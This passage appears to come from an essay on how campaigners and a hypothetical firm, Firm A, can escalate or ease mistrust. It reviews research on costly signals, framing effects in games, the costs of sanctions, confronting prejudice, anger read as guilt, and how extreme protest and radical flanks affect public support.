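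The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled how mistrust can spiral between people who reason correctly. He starts from the security dilemma, in which one party's precautions frighten another. A precaution should alarm people only if untrustworthy parties are more likely than trustworthy ones to take it.

Suppose the campaigners and Firm A are in an assurance game with the scores given earlier, so the campaigners should cooperate only if they think the firm is more than 50% likely to cooperate. They think there is a 60% chance that the firm is trustworthy, meaning that it would keep a bargain if they did. Then Firm A hires a notorious libel lawyer.

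- If trustworthy and untrustworthy firms are equally likely to do this, the campaigners have learned nothing. They should stay at 60% and keep cooperating.
- If 80% of untrustworthy firms would do it but only 40% of trustworthy ones, their estimate should fall to 43%. They should stop cooperating, although the firm may have hired the lawyer out of fear.
- If 70% of trustworthy firms would do it, because campaigners scare them, the estimate falls only to 57%, and cooperation survives.

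The last two cases differ only in how frightening the campaigners think they seem to the firm. If they assume a decent firm knows it has nothing to fear from them, they will see the lawyer as a sign of guilt. Jervis described this mistake by peaceful parties, and it is a misunderstanding in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's sense. Once the campaigners stop cooperating, Firm A has to make the same calculation about them and may make the same mistake.

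Each side learns less from the other's hostile acts as the conflict goes on. Once a fight is fully under way, even a trustworthy party will fight back, so its attacks no longer distinguish it from an untrustworthy one. Two trustworthy parties can get stuck fighting, because each sees exactly what it would see if the other were untrustworthy and gets no new evidence to change its mind.

### Costly conciliatory signals

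A friendly act can supply that evidence, as long as an untrustworthy party wouldn't imitate it. Suppose the fight currently gives Firm A a score of 1. A trustworthy firm that regained the campaigners' trust would cooperate and score 4, a gain of 3. An untrustworthy one would betray them and score 5, a gain of 4. The firm is considering three gestures, with these invented costs:

| Gesture | Cost to a trustworthy firm | Cost to an untrustworthy firm | Who would make it to gain trust |
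|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly press release | 0.1 | 0.1 | Both |
| A large gift to a health charity | 3.5 | 3.5 | Only the untrustworthy firm |
| All test data to an independent laboratory | 1 | 5 | Only the trustworthy firm |

A press release from a firm gives campaigns no reassurance, because any firm would issue one whatever it intended. An expensive gift is worse than useless, because a firm that plans a betrayal has more to gain from being trusted and so will spend more on the gift. Handing over data does reassure, because it does much more damage to a firm with something to hide. Campaigns that want reassurance should ask for a gesture that would spoil the plan they fear, however much or little it costs.

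Kydd's example is the end of the Cold War. He argues that Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts at cooperation succeeded only when they required sacrifices, as with the Soviet withdrawals from Afghanistan and eastern Europe. American leaders then concluded that the Soviet Union preferred to cooperate. Troops stationed in eastern Europe would have been most useful to a government that meant to attack the West, so withdrawing them was good evidence that the Soviet Union didn't intend to attack.

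These gestures also make the party that offers them vulnerable. A trustworthy firm that sends its data to a laboratory loses 1 point if the campaigners treat the results fairly. If they search the results for scare stories, the firm may lose more than the 3 points it would gain from being trusted. A trustworthy firm that distrusts the campaigners may therefore stay silent, and they will take its silence as evidence against it. It could start by sharing one file to see what they do with it, but a single file is less convincing.

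Scholars of international relations disagree about whether well-meaning states can reassure each other (Yoder and Haynes 2020). Pessimists think states have to assume the worst about each other, so even well-meaning ones end up in conflict. Others reply that a well-meaning state should always be able to find a signal that is risky enough to be believed but not too risky to send. Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, since there was little other evidence on how states reassure each other, and report strong support for it. Their participants didn't have shareholders, lawyers or a history of insults, so reassurance may be harder for the campaigners.

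When a party concedes under pressure, the concession can tell the other side little about how that party will behave later. If Firm A opens its files because a judge is about to order it to, the campaigners learn very little about what it will do when the case is over.

### "Wall Street" and "Community"

Something as slight as a game's name can also shift expectations. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had 48 male students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, telling some it was called the "Wall Street Game" and others it was called the "Community Game". Cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher in the Community Game, according to *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), which reviews this research.

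The researchers had chosen students whose peers thought them especially likely or unlikely to cooperate, but these reputations did not predict who cooperated. The label had a similar effect on 40 Israeli pilot trainees. Neither the trainees' flight instructors nor a separate group of students foresaw how much the name would matter. People explained behavior by character and overlooked the label, as observers in the attribution experiments overlooked other circumstances.

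Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) ran a larger test in Stockholm, in which students played once, for real money, with an anonymous partner. In the "Stock Market Game", 26.4% cooperated, compared with 44.9% in the "Community Game".

The researchers then tested possible explanations with further versions of the game. When a computer chose the partner's move, the label made almost no difference (26.8% versus 28.7%). It still made no significant difference when the partner could see the player's choice, which counts against the idea that people cooperate under a friendly name to look good. The effect was also absent when the players moved in turn and the second saw the first's choice before responding. If the word "Community" made people kinder, it should have made the second player kinder too. The results fit better with the idea that many people are willing to cooperate if their partner does,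 and use the label to guess what the partner will do.

Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2019), in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, found the same pattern with a different change of wording. In the first version, each of two players could transfer money to the other, while in the second, each could transfer the other's money to themselves. The possible outcomes were identical. People cooperated more than twice as much in the first version and expected more cooperation from their partners. The wording had no significant effect when only one player made a decision and so didn't have to guess what the other would do.

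Later tests of labels have given mixed results. The review lists these comparisons between a friendly label and a commercial or official one:

| Labels | Players in a group | Difference in cooperation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Community or Wall Street (the original) | 2 | +34.6 |
| Community or Stock Market (Stockholm) | 2 | +18.5 |
| Community or Stock Exchange | 2 | +10.7 |
| Community or Banker | 2 | −8.9 |
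| Community or Stock Exchange | 4 | −0.5 |
| Teamwork or Paying Taxes | 4 | +8.7 |

The five later differences average about 6 points, unweighted by study size, so the original result is a poor guide to the usual effect of changing the name. The effect may also vary between people. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2013), in *Gender differences in social framing effects*, report that women were highly sensitive to the label and men were not, which is hard to reconcile with the large effect on the 48 men in the original study.

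These comparisons can't show whether an adversarial label lowers cooperation or a friendly one raises it, because they lack a neutral version. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* includes an experiment with one, in which 188 people in Zurich played in groups of four and could each contribute up to 20 points to a shared pot. In a single round, the labels made no significant difference. Over ten further rounds, average contributions were 11.19 points in the Community Game, 8.33 in the neutral game and 7.44 in the Wall Street Game. Compared with the neutral game, the Community label raised contributions significantly, but the Wall Street label didn't significantly lower them.

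Goerg and colleagues describe an experiment by Engel and Rand (2014) with a contrary result. People behaved in the neutral version much as they did in the cooperative one, and cooperated less in the competitive one. The Zurich experiment had only two sessions for each label, and players within a session influenced one another, so one session with unusually low cooperation could account for much of its result. On this evidence, adversarial framing alone probably lowers cooperation by between zero and twenty points, and the campaigners shouldn't assume the upper figure.

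The label seemed to matter most to people who were already inclined to share. In Zurich, their contributions fell from 76% of their points in the first round to 67% in the last in the Community Game, and from 49% to 28% in the Wall Street Game. More self-interested players reduced their contributions under every label. If this holds in public disputes, campaigners who talk of war would first lose the cooperation of the people at Firm A who were most willing to give it. But "Wall Street" is a mild label compared with "poisoners", and the researchers in these experiments never called the other player an enemy.

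### From two parties to many

A public dispute has many more than two players, and the campaign alone includes many people. Suppose it has 200 volunteers, and each has a 1 in 500 chance in any month of doing something vicious in its name. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given month is about 33%. If Firm A holds the whole campaign responsible, it will see an unprovoked attack roughly every three months, however carefully the leaders behave.

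Generous tit-for-tat can't make up for mistakes at that rate. If both sides forgive one offence in three and the firm makes no mistakes, the firm will behave well in about 69% of months and the campaign in only 53%. The campaign's leaders can do more by disowning the volunteer and accepting the firm's anger without retaliating, as a contrite player would. This is harder in public than in a computer tournament, because a lawyer may quote the apology in court and some volunteers will think it cowardly.

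Retaliation also becomes less accurate with more players. In a two-player game, it can only hit the offender. If Firm A breaks a promise and campaigners respond by attacking the whole industry, they also punish Firm B, which may have kept its promises and now has less reason to keep them. Tit-for-tat applies to a public dispute only to the extent that campaigners can single out the firm that misbehaved.

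A conciliatory signal may convince some people and not others, because they start with different levels of trust. Suppose that trustworthy firms are four times as likely as untrustworthy ones to hand over their data. After Firm A hands over its data, a campaigner who had given it a 30% chance of being trustworthy should raise that to 63%, and would be willing to cooperate. One who began at 10% should rise only to 31%, and would still refuse. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the firm will see that it gave up something valuable and that some campaigners are still attacking it.

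According to the review, labels generally have weaker effects in games with several players than in games with two, although repeated play may bring the effects out, as in Zurich. In the experiments, the researchers chose the label and nobody contested it, but in a public dispute Firm A may call the talks a partnership while a newspaper calls them a war. Firm A's managers will judge the campaigners' intentions mostly from the campaigners' past actions.

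## How well-meaning people respond to distrust, accusation and anger

Firm A's managers may be decent people who released early because they feared Firm B. To learn whether hostility backfires against people like them in particular, researchers would need to compare harsh and mild treatment of people with and without ill intent. Few experiments do this, because it is much easier to give participants a role or a rebuke than to make them malicious. Most of the evidence comes from similar situations, such as games in which players share money voluntarily until someone threatens them.

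The results also depend on what the researchers measure. A rebuke can change someone's behaviour within minutes without changing their beliefs, or change both and still leave them unwilling to deal with the critic. Most of the experiments measure immediate behaviour and some measure beliefs, but hardly any test whether the target would cooperate with the same critic again. The campaigners need to know this if they want Firm A's data next year.

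### Minimums and fines

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied a game in which an agent chose how much work to do for a principal, who could first impose a minimum. Most agents did less when the principal imposed one. When asked about the minimum, most of the agents who did less said they took it as a sign of distrust.

Setting a minimum did not always leave the principals worse off, because it also makes people who would have done very little do more. Suppose, as an invented example, that Firm A would send the campaigners 25 test files if they asked. A formal minimum annoys its managers, who then send 12 files, or the minimum if that is higher. The campaigners then get 13 fewer files than by asking if the minimum is 5 or 10, and 5 fewer if it is 20. They get more than by asking only if the minimum is above 25.

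Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, tested the effect of a threat. They gave an investor and a trustee 10 money units each. The investor could send the trustee any part of the 10, which the experimenters then tripled. The investor also said how much they wanted back, and the trustee returned as much or as little as they liked. The players were anonymous and played together only once, so trustees had nothing to gain by returning money. Even so, 19 of the first 24 trustees returned some.

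In another 45 pairs, the investor could threaten to fine the trustee 4 units for returning less than the requested amount. The trustee learned whether the investor had made this threat, then decided what to return. Thirty investors made the threat and fifteen chose not to.

| Average per pair | No fine available | Fine available, investor holds back | Investor threatens fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor sends | 6.5 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
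| Trustee returns | 7.8 | 12.5 | 6.0 |
| Share of the tripled sum returned | 40.6% | 47.6% | 30.3% |
| Investor ends with | 11.3 | 13.8 | 9.2 |

Investors who threatened the fine ended up, on average, with less than the 10 units they started with. A third of the trustees they threatened returned nothing, while every trustee whose investor chose not to threaten the fine returned something.

Part of the gap arose because the investors who didn't threaten a fine had also sent more, and trustees tend to repay generosity. But when Fehr and Rockenbach adjusted for the amounts sent and requested, the threat still lowered returns by 4.56 units. That is close to the size of the fine, but at least half of the trustees who paid the fine had returned nothing, so trustees weren't just subtracting it from what they would have returned.

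The threat's effect depended heavily on how much the investor asked for. If the trustee returns two-thirds of the tripled sum, both players earn the same. When investors asked for that much or less, the threat lowered returns from 43% to 35.2% of the tripled sum, a difference that could easily be chance. When they asked for more, it lowered returns from 60.1% to 22%. These groups were small, but the pattern fits other experiments, in which letting players punish people who contribute nothing to a common pot increases cooperation. Fehr and Rockenbach think punishment works there because players regard it as legitimate, since the punisher isn't using it to grab a bigger share.

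On this reasoning, if the campaigners threatened to sue Firm A unless it accepted independent tests, decent managers might resent the threat but behave much as before. If the campaigners also demanded that the firm fund their office, the same threat could lose them most of the managers' goodwill.

The fine was also too small to compel anyone. A purely selfish trustee who had received 30 units and was asked to return 20 would keep all 30 and pay the fine of 4. A fine of 25 would probably have made even insulted trustees comply. The worst threats may therefore be those large enough to offend but too small to force compliance. A vocal campaign with little money is likely to make threats of this kind.

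People may make such threats even when they know the threats can backfire. Fehr and Rockenbach showed 50 new investors how trustees had behaved with and without the threat, and 34 of them still threatened the fine. They apparently wanted to be able to punish a cheat, even if making the threat left them poorer. Some campaigners may likewise care more about making Firm A suffer than about getting the tests done.

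### Telling people they have been bigoted

Experiments on prejudice have had more favorable results for accusers. In this research, confronting someone means telling them that you object to their prejudiced remark or act. In a common version of the experiment, participants see photographs with short descriptions and say what they infer about each person. One photograph is of a Black man, described as someone who can be found behind bars. A participant who answers "criminal" has used a stereotype, because the man might be a bartender. Someone then points this out to some participants, and every participant responds to a second set of photographs and descriptions.

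*The Confronting Prejudiced Responses (CPR) Model* (2019) describes a 2006 experiment in which Czopp, Monteith and Mark induced White participants to respond in ways that people could construe as biased. After a confrontation, participants used fewer stereotypes. They are a reasonable stand-in for people who do something wrong without meaning to, although the experiment didn't compare them with people who meant it.

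In *Does Confronting Prejudice Reduce Intergroup Bias?*, Wood, Persson and colleagues (2025) combined 91 results from 36 groups of participants. Confrontation reduced bias by 0.54 standard deviations on average, so a typical person who had been confronted showed less bias than about 70% of those who had not. Results varied so much that Wood and colleagues estimate a new study could plausibly find anything from a small increase in bias to a very large reduction.

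The average also hides a difference between conduct and belief. Confrontation had a medium-to-large effect on people's use of stereotypes and smaller effects on their behaviour and their intentions to watch themselves in future, but no significant effect on the prejudiced beliefs they reported. People who stop saying "criminal" may just have learned what not to say. That is a success for someone who wants a remark to stop, but it would be less of one for the campaigners, because they would have to keep watching managers who privately still think six weeks of tests is enough.

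How harshly people were confronted made surprisingly little difference. Alexander Czopp's *Lessons in the Delicate Art of Confronting Offensive Speech*, from Western Washington University, describes how researchers told some participants "That's racist!" and asked others whether everyone should be treated the same. Participants differed in how angry and defensive they became, but they usually showed less bias on later tests. Wood and colleagues also found no significant difference between styles of confrontation, though they report that people feel better about less hostile critics.

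This counts against the view that harsh words always harden people, but it isn't much of an argument for using them. If a harsh confrontation changes conduct no more than a mild one and makes the target dislike the critic more, the mild one is better whenever the two people have to deal with each other again.

The research also tests a narrow range of harshness. Most of the confrontations that Wood and colleagues reviewed explained what was wrong with the remark, so the review mostly compared explaining with explaining aggressively. One of the aggressive versions warned people that others might dislike them and refuse to hire them. None of the quoted examples is nearly as harsh as calling somebody a murderer outside a school. The two researchers who sorted the confrontations by style also agreed only moderately well, which would tend to obscure any difference between the styles.

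Few studies followed participants beyond a single session. Rutgers' *Speaking Up Against Bigotry Can Reduce Bad Behavior* describes one exception, in which researchers made a gentle remark about the stereotype and called the students back a week later. Wood and colleagues cite this research as evidence that the effect can last a week. Nearly all the participants lived in the United States, and most were students.

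### Conscience and the surrounding norms

One theory in Wood and colleagues' review, by Monteith and colleagues, explains why confrontation might work best on well-meaning people. It proposes the following steps:

1. The critic points out a gap between what the person did and a standard the person accepts.
2. The person feels guilty or annoyed with themselves, and thinks about what happened.
3. The next time a similar situation comes up, they notice and hold back.

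In this theory, a person who is confronted first accepts the charge as valid, then feels worse about themselves, and so changes their behaviour. If they think the charge is invalid, the process stops at the first step. Nobody had directly tested whether people need to accept the charge. There is growing evidence that people do feel worse about themselves after a confrontation, and that this partly accounts for the change in their behaviour.

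Participants in these experiments could hardly deny having typed "criminal" a few minutes earlier, but Firm A's managers can dispute almost everything they are accused of. They may believe that the tests were adequate, that people would have died if they had delayed, or that the campaigners don't understand the data. If the theory is right, even decent managers won't feel guilty about an accusation they consider false, and the campaigners may take their lack of guilt as proof of bad character.

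The people around the target may influence the response as much as the target's conscience does. Kroeper, in *Expecting Prejudice Confrontation to Backfire*, notes that confrontation has reduced stereotyping even in highly prejudiced people who reject egalitarian values. They hadn't violated their own values, so they were perhaps adjusting to what others would tolerate. But Kroeper also points out that the experiments all took place where egalitarian norms are strong. Inside Firm A, most people may think the early release was brave. A manager who hears "you put people at risk" from a campaigner and "ignore them" from forty colleagues is in a setting the research hasn't covered.

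Who makes the accusation could matter too. In several studies that Wood and colleagues describe, people thought critics from the insulted group were overreacting or complaining, and took them less seriously than outside critics, possibly because the group's members have a stake in the outcome. However, the two kinds of critic reduced bias about equally on average. People may see critics with a stake in the outcome as biased but also as better informed.

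### Rebukes from strangers online

The laboratory participants had agreed to take part in a study and mostly heard the criticism in private. People online have no reason to be polite to a stranger who rebukes them in public.

In 2015 Munger identified 242 white men on Twitter who had directed a racial slur at another user, sent automated rebukes to most of them, and left about 50 alone for comparison. Of the people studied in this research, these men probably come closest to having ill intent. The mild rebuke reminded them that the people they harassed were real and could be hurt. Munger varied whether the account sending it appeared to belong to a white or a Black man, and whether it had hardly any followers or at least 500. Only rebukes from the white account with many followers significantly reduced the men's use of the slur, by about 0.26 uses a day in the first week compared with men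 who received no rebuke. The effect shrank over the following month and had disappeared after two months.

Among the 84 men who showed a real name or photograph, no version of the rebuke reduced use of the slur, and those rebuked by a Black man with few followers used it more. This is a backfire, but it occurred in one small subgroup in one condition and Munger hadn't predicted it, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Munger's was the only field experiment Wood and colleagues found to include, and its average effects were not significantly different from zero.

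Researchers have since paid more attention to tone and content. In *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on American users who had posted 2,102 racist or xenophobic tweets. They sent some users a reply that only expressed disapproval. They invited others to see things from the perspective of the people they had attacked, for instance by recalling a time when they were themselves attacked online. A control group got no reply.

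| | No reply | Disapproval | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who deleted the tweet | 5.1% | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| Average likes on the tweet | 1.98 | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Xenophobic share of the sender's tweets in the next four weeks | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Perspective replies significantly increased deletions compared with no reply, but disapproving replies didn't. It took about 28 perspective replies to get one extra deletion. The difference between perspective and disapproval was too small to be sure of, so the experiment doesn't establish that empathy works better than disapproval. Neither kind of reply significantly reduced what senders posted over the next four weeks. According to Gennaro and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Hangartner and colleagues (2021) also found empathy the most promising of several common approaches, and it significantly increased deletions.

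Of the senders' 418 replies to the criticism, only 13 were apologetic, 180 repeated the insult or attacked the critic, and the rest were neutral. An appeal to empathy drew about as many attacks as plain disapproval did. Someone may delete a tweet and stay just as hostile, or reply abusively and then post fewer hostile tweets. Campaigners who judge a letter to Firm A by the tone of the reply could easily misjudge whether it worked.

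Neither experiment tried insulting the senders. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* is more useful here because it examines how people answered each other in more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter over four years. Plain opinions without insults were followed by the least hate and toxicity, even when the opinions weren't factual. Sarcasm could help too, especially where organised extremist groups were active. The researchers matched similar exchanges, but they didn't assign the replies, and people may save their insults for discussions that are already going badly.

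### Anger that looks like guilt

An innocent person who responds to an accusation with anger or silence can look guilty. *Anger Damns the Innocent* (DeCelles, Adams and colleagues, 2021) reports six studies of this. In one, almost 2,000 people watched clips from a television courtroom show, and the angrier an accused person seemed, the guiltier they thought that person was. In another, participants read about a man accused of armed robbery who was calm, irritated, angry or silent. They thought him guiltier if he was irritated or angry than if he was calm, and guiltiest if he was silent. Fraud investigators and auditors also treated anger as a sign of guilt.

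The researchers then tested whether anger is a sign of guilt. In a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, they describe giving people either an easy editing task (capitalising letters) or a harder one (finding adverbs). They then told everyone that they hadn't followed the instructions faithfully and might lose a $2 bonus. People given the easy task, most of whom had done it correctly, were angrier than people given the harder one. Whichever task they had, people who had done it correctly were also angrier than those who hadn't. Participants who recalled a false accusation from their own lives reported more anger than those who recalled a true one.

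This experiment comes closer than the others to varying whether the target deserved the treatment. But someone who misses a few adverbs has made an honest mistake, so even the participants who deserved the accusation mostly had no ill intent. The experiment therefore compares people who were right with people who were wrong. Anger also followed what people believed about themselves, so a research director who has deceived herself about the product will feel as wronged as an innocent one would. Darden, the business school of one of the researchers, notes that guilty people may also be angry because someone caught them or treated them badly.

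A small misreading of anger can have large effects if it repeats. Say that 60% of managers without ill intent would reply angrily to being called poisoners, and 40% of managers with it. Starting from the campaigners' estimate of 14%, an angry reply should lower the chance of ill intent:

1/6 × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 1/9, or 10%

Campaigners who get the two percentages the wrong way round will raise it instead:

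1/6 × (0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 1/4, or 20%

If they respond with another accusation, get another angry reply and make the same mistake, they reach 27%, then 36%, and after the fourth reply 46%. That is above the 40% at which the earlier calculation justified denouncing Firm A, although the campaigners have learned nothing except that its managers dislike being called poisoners. (They are also counting what is really one piece of evidence four times.)

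Firm A can't easily solve its problem by having its lawyers tell everyone to say nothing, because people took silence as a worse sign than anger. A calm denial would serve it best, but that may be the hardest reply for an innocent person to give, and a practised liar may give it well.

### Anger across the table

Anger can win concessions in a negotiation even if it changes nobody's mind. One way it could do this is by making the other side think that the deal is about to collapse. In 2004, Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead studied how anger wins concessions, and later research has asked when it provokes open or covert retaliation instead.

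Consider a negotiation in which Firm A can offer to pause sales for three months, at a cost of 2, or for six months, at a cost of 4. The campaigners will certainly accept six months. If they reject the offer, they will sue, which will cost the firm 10. When they seem calm, its managers think there is a 10% chance that they will reject three months. When they seem furious, the managers put it at 40%. The expected cost of offering three months is:

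calm: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8

furious: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2

The managers offer calm campaigners three months and furious ones six. The anger doesn't change the managers' opinion of the product, and it may worsen their opinion of the campaigners.

This works only because the firm has a lot to lose. If a lawsuit would cost it only 5, offering three months to furious campaigners has an expected cost of 3.2, and the managers will take the risk. Like the recruits with a better job to fall back on, they have less to lose by being stubborn. It also fails if the managers think the anger is an act, or if the campaigners are furious at every meeting, because then the managers can't learn anything from the anger about a particular offer.

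Managers who concede because they have no alternative may take revenge later, and so may managers who felt humiliated while making a settlement, even a fair one. After agreeing to pause for six months, Firm A could still deliver its test data as thousands of scanned pages in no particular order. The campaigners would credit their anger for the pause and probably blame the scanned pages on the managers' bad character.

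### Accusing the act or the person

Nearly all the successful confrontations were about something the person had just done. Even "That's racist!" is about a remark. In the terms used for Firm A, this is mostly criticism, some of it severe, and it is much milder than the hostile tactics the campaigners are considering. The results therefore give good reason to tell decent people bluntly what they have done wrong, but much less reason to tell them what sort of people they are.

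An accusation about character can also remove the reason to comply. Suppose independent tests would cost Firm A 3. If the campaigners' attack on the early release costs the firm 5, and they promise to stop once the tests are under way, the firm gains 2 by running them. If they instead call the managers murderers, the cost may rise to 8. But people who believe the charge won't forgive the managers for running tests, so the tests might reduce the cost only to 6. The firm would then lose 1 by running them.

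The same arithmetic is a reason to state in advance what would end a boycott or a lawsuit, and to choose something the managers could regard as fair. In the trust game, trustees returned more when the investor visibly chose not to threaten a fine than when the investor threatened one or had no fine available. Campaigners with a strong legal case could also hold back, by showing it to Firm A's lawyers and asking for the tests before suing. But the fifteen investors who held back risked only a few units of money, and they were dealing with people who knew nothing about them. If Firm A's managers have spent a year reading that they are poisoners, they may think the campaigners are holding back because the case is weak.

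## What hostile campaigns do to organisations and to public support

Firm A could postpone its release even if none of its managers changed their minds, because campaigners can also try to influence the customers, staff, insurers and regulators it depends on. Most of these people will follow the dispute from a distance, and a tactic that hurts the firm may also turn them against the campaigners.

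### How pressure reaches a company

Suppose that waiting six months for independent tests would cost Firm A $10 million, and a campaign would impose the following costs on the firm if it didn't wait. All the numbers are invented.

| Route | What happens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | A boycott removes 5% of $200 million in sales, on which the firm makes 30% | $3 million |
| Staff | Twenty engineers resign, and each costs $200,000 to replace | $4 million |
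| Insurance | The firm's insurer reads about the missing tests and raises its premium | $2 million |
| Regulators | Complaints lead to an inquiry, which the firm's lawyers have to answer | $2 million |

Going ahead would cost $11 million, so the managers should wait. Greedy and conscientious managers would both reach this conclusion, so campaigners can use pressure without knowing a firm's intent. Pressure suits structural conflict especially well because it changes the situation managers face, and so would also influence well-meaning replacements. It is least reliable against managers whose pride or spite would lead them to pay rather than give in.

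Hostility could raise or lower this total. If the campaigners call the managers poisoners, the extra news coverage might raise the lost sales from 5% to 7%, which adds $1.2 million. But engineers who would have resigned over the missing tests may stay to support colleagues under attack. If none of them resigns, the total falls to $8.2 million and the firm goes ahead with the release.

It is hard to tell from share prices whether a boycott is working. Firm A's shares may fall because investors expect the boycott to hurt sales, or because they expect the managers to give in and pay for the tests. The campaigners would get their tests only in the second case. A fall may also be brief. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, cite research in which the effects of climate strikes on share prices faded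 quickly.

### Sweatshops in Indonesia

Wages are easier to interpret. In *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, Harrison and Scorse (2010) studied 1990s campaigns against poor conditions in Indonesian factories that supplied foreign brands. They compared wage growth before and after the campaigns began at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the targeted regions or sectors. The campaigns led to large real wage increases. They also reduced investment and profits and made smaller plants more likely to close, but Harrison and Scorse found no significant effect on employment.

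*Moving Up or Moving Out?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2004), an earlier version of the research, found that real wages for unskilled workers at targeted plants rose by 50% through the combined effect of the campaigns and a higher legal minimum wage, so the campaigns' own effect was smaller. The higher minimum wage reduced unskilled employment, but the campaigns did not, because surviving plants hired enough people to make up for the closures. That may have depended on the growing demand for Indonesian textiles, clothing and footwear, which Harrison and Scorse (2005) describe in *Improving the conditions of workers?*. In a shrinking market, the same wage increase might have closed more plants without creating jobs elsewhere.

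This is good evidence that pressure can change what companies do, and it didn't require the factory owners to become kinder. But the research compares places with and without campaigns, so it doesn't show that hostility helped, or whether politer campaigns would have raised wages by more or less.

### Two groups with one target

Campaigners often disagree about whether to fight a company or work with it, but one group's threats can make another group's offer worth accepting to the company. Suppose a confrontational group's campaign costs Firm A 6 units. Independent tests would cost it 4, or 3 if a cooperative group helped to design them.

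- **The confrontational group alone.** It doesn't trust the firm, so running the tests reduces the cost of its campaign only from 6 to 5. The firm would pay 4 to save 1, and refuses.
- **The cooperative group alone.** Nobody is threatening the firm. It would pay 3 for a little goodwill, worth perhaps 1, and refuses.
- **Both groups.** The cooperative group publicly endorses the tests, most of the public believes it, and the cost of the other group's campaign falls from 6 to 1. The firm pays 3 to save 5, and runs the tests.

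The arrangement depends on the endorsement being worth something. If the confrontational group persuades everyone that the cooperative one has sold out, the firm again faces a critic it can't satisfy. But if the cooperative group will endorse a weak test that costs only 1, the firm will choose that test, and the confrontational group would be right to object.

### When a government is the target

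A government's domestic audience may reward it for defying foreigners. Suppose it has jailed a newspaper editor. Releasing her would weaken the ministers' control over the press, a loss they value at 1, but other countries are offering trade they value at 3 in return. If an ally asks quietly, the ministers can present the release as their own idea and come out 2 ahead. If a rival power denounces their country as barbaric, releasing her looks like surrender, and they also lose popularity they value at 4. They would then be 2 worse off, so the editor stays in jail.

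The ministers are equally cynical in both cases, but how much they lose by giving in depends on who is asking and whether the demand seems to insult the whole country. A denunciation can still be useful if it is meant to warn other governments against jailing editors. Politicians may also keep up a denunciation long after it has stopped helping the editor, because it wins them votes at home.

Firm A's managers have a smaller audience of the same kind in their own staff. If the campaigners accuse everyone who works there of killing people, a manager who agrees to the tests may seem to her staff to be admitting that the accusation is true.

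### The activist's dilemma

Onlookers can support a cause but dislike the people campaigning for it. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) describes six experiments, three of them preregistered, on how people react to extreme protest, defined as protest that observers see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. According to PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020), 3,399 people took part.

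In all six experiments, participants supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme. In five, they also supported its central cause less. Feinberg and colleagues trace this to identification, the sense of being like the protesters and belonging with them. Observers thought the extreme actions immoral, felt less emotional connection to the movement, identified with it less and so supported it less. Whether they had agreed with the movement beforehand made little difference. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Activist's Dilemma* describes how liberals turned against protesters who trapped Donald Trump's supporters in traffic on the way to a rally, and how conservatives turned against protesters who blocked the entrance of an abortion clinic. Extreme protests against Trump also made participants more willing to support him.

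Extreme protest also attracts attention and puts pressure on institutions, which creates a dilemma that activists may not realise they face. In a pilot study by the same researchers, all but seven of the 121 activists surveyed were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action. The activists believed it would increase popular support.

James Ozden, who has researched protest with Social Change Lab, objects in *Feinberg et al., 2020* that the experiments showed every participant a protest, whereas in real life a blockade reaches far more people than a march. For example, a blockade that won over 1% of the ten million people who heard about it would gain 100,000 supporters, while a march that won over 2% of one million would gain 20,000.

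This is right as long as the blockade wins anybody over. If it instead puts off 1% of its audience, the extra coverage makes things worse, and the campaign loses 100,000 supporters. Comparing an extreme protest with a moderate one can't distinguish these cases without a control group of people who read about no protest.

### The radical flank

An unpopular group may still help its more moderate allies. The radical flank effect is a change in support for moderate groups caused by the presence of more extreme groups in the same movement. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term in 1984, after studying donations to American civil rights organisations in the 1960s. Haines argued that more radical Black organisations, among which he counted Martin Luther King's, had prompted white donors to give more to moderate ones such as the NAACP.

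*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the idea with two experiments on 2,772 people. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the activist's dilemma. Participants read about a group whose tactics differed between participants, then about a peaceful group that was described the same way to everyone. In the first experiment, about animal rights, some read that the first group held marches, while others read that it blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence against farmers.

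| Average support in the animal rights experiment | First group is peaceful | First group is extreme |
|---|---|---|
| For the first group | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| For the second, always peaceful group | 5.01 | 5.25 |

After reading about an extreme group, participants thought the peaceful group less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Support for the peaceful group rose by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments, the first about animal rights and the second about climate change. That is a small gain, and in the animal rights experiment the extreme group lost about four times as much support as the peaceful one gained. Extreme tactics caused the effect, while extreme demands mostly didn't. Support for the wider cause stayed the same in both experiments.

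Simpson and colleagues point out that their design probably favours this result, because people who read about two groups within minutes of each other will naturally compare them. If they had read about the peaceful group weeks later, they might have lumped the two together.

Later experiments have been inconsistent. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, found that a violent group increased support for a peaceful one in a study about university catering. Average support for the peaceful group was 4.12 out of 7 next to a violent group and 3.36 next to another peaceful one. In a second study, about fracking, the contrast mainly reduced support for the violent group. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the catering comparison with 127 Americans and found almost no difference. A modest effect could easily go undetected in a sample that small, but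 an effect as large as the original would probably have shown up.

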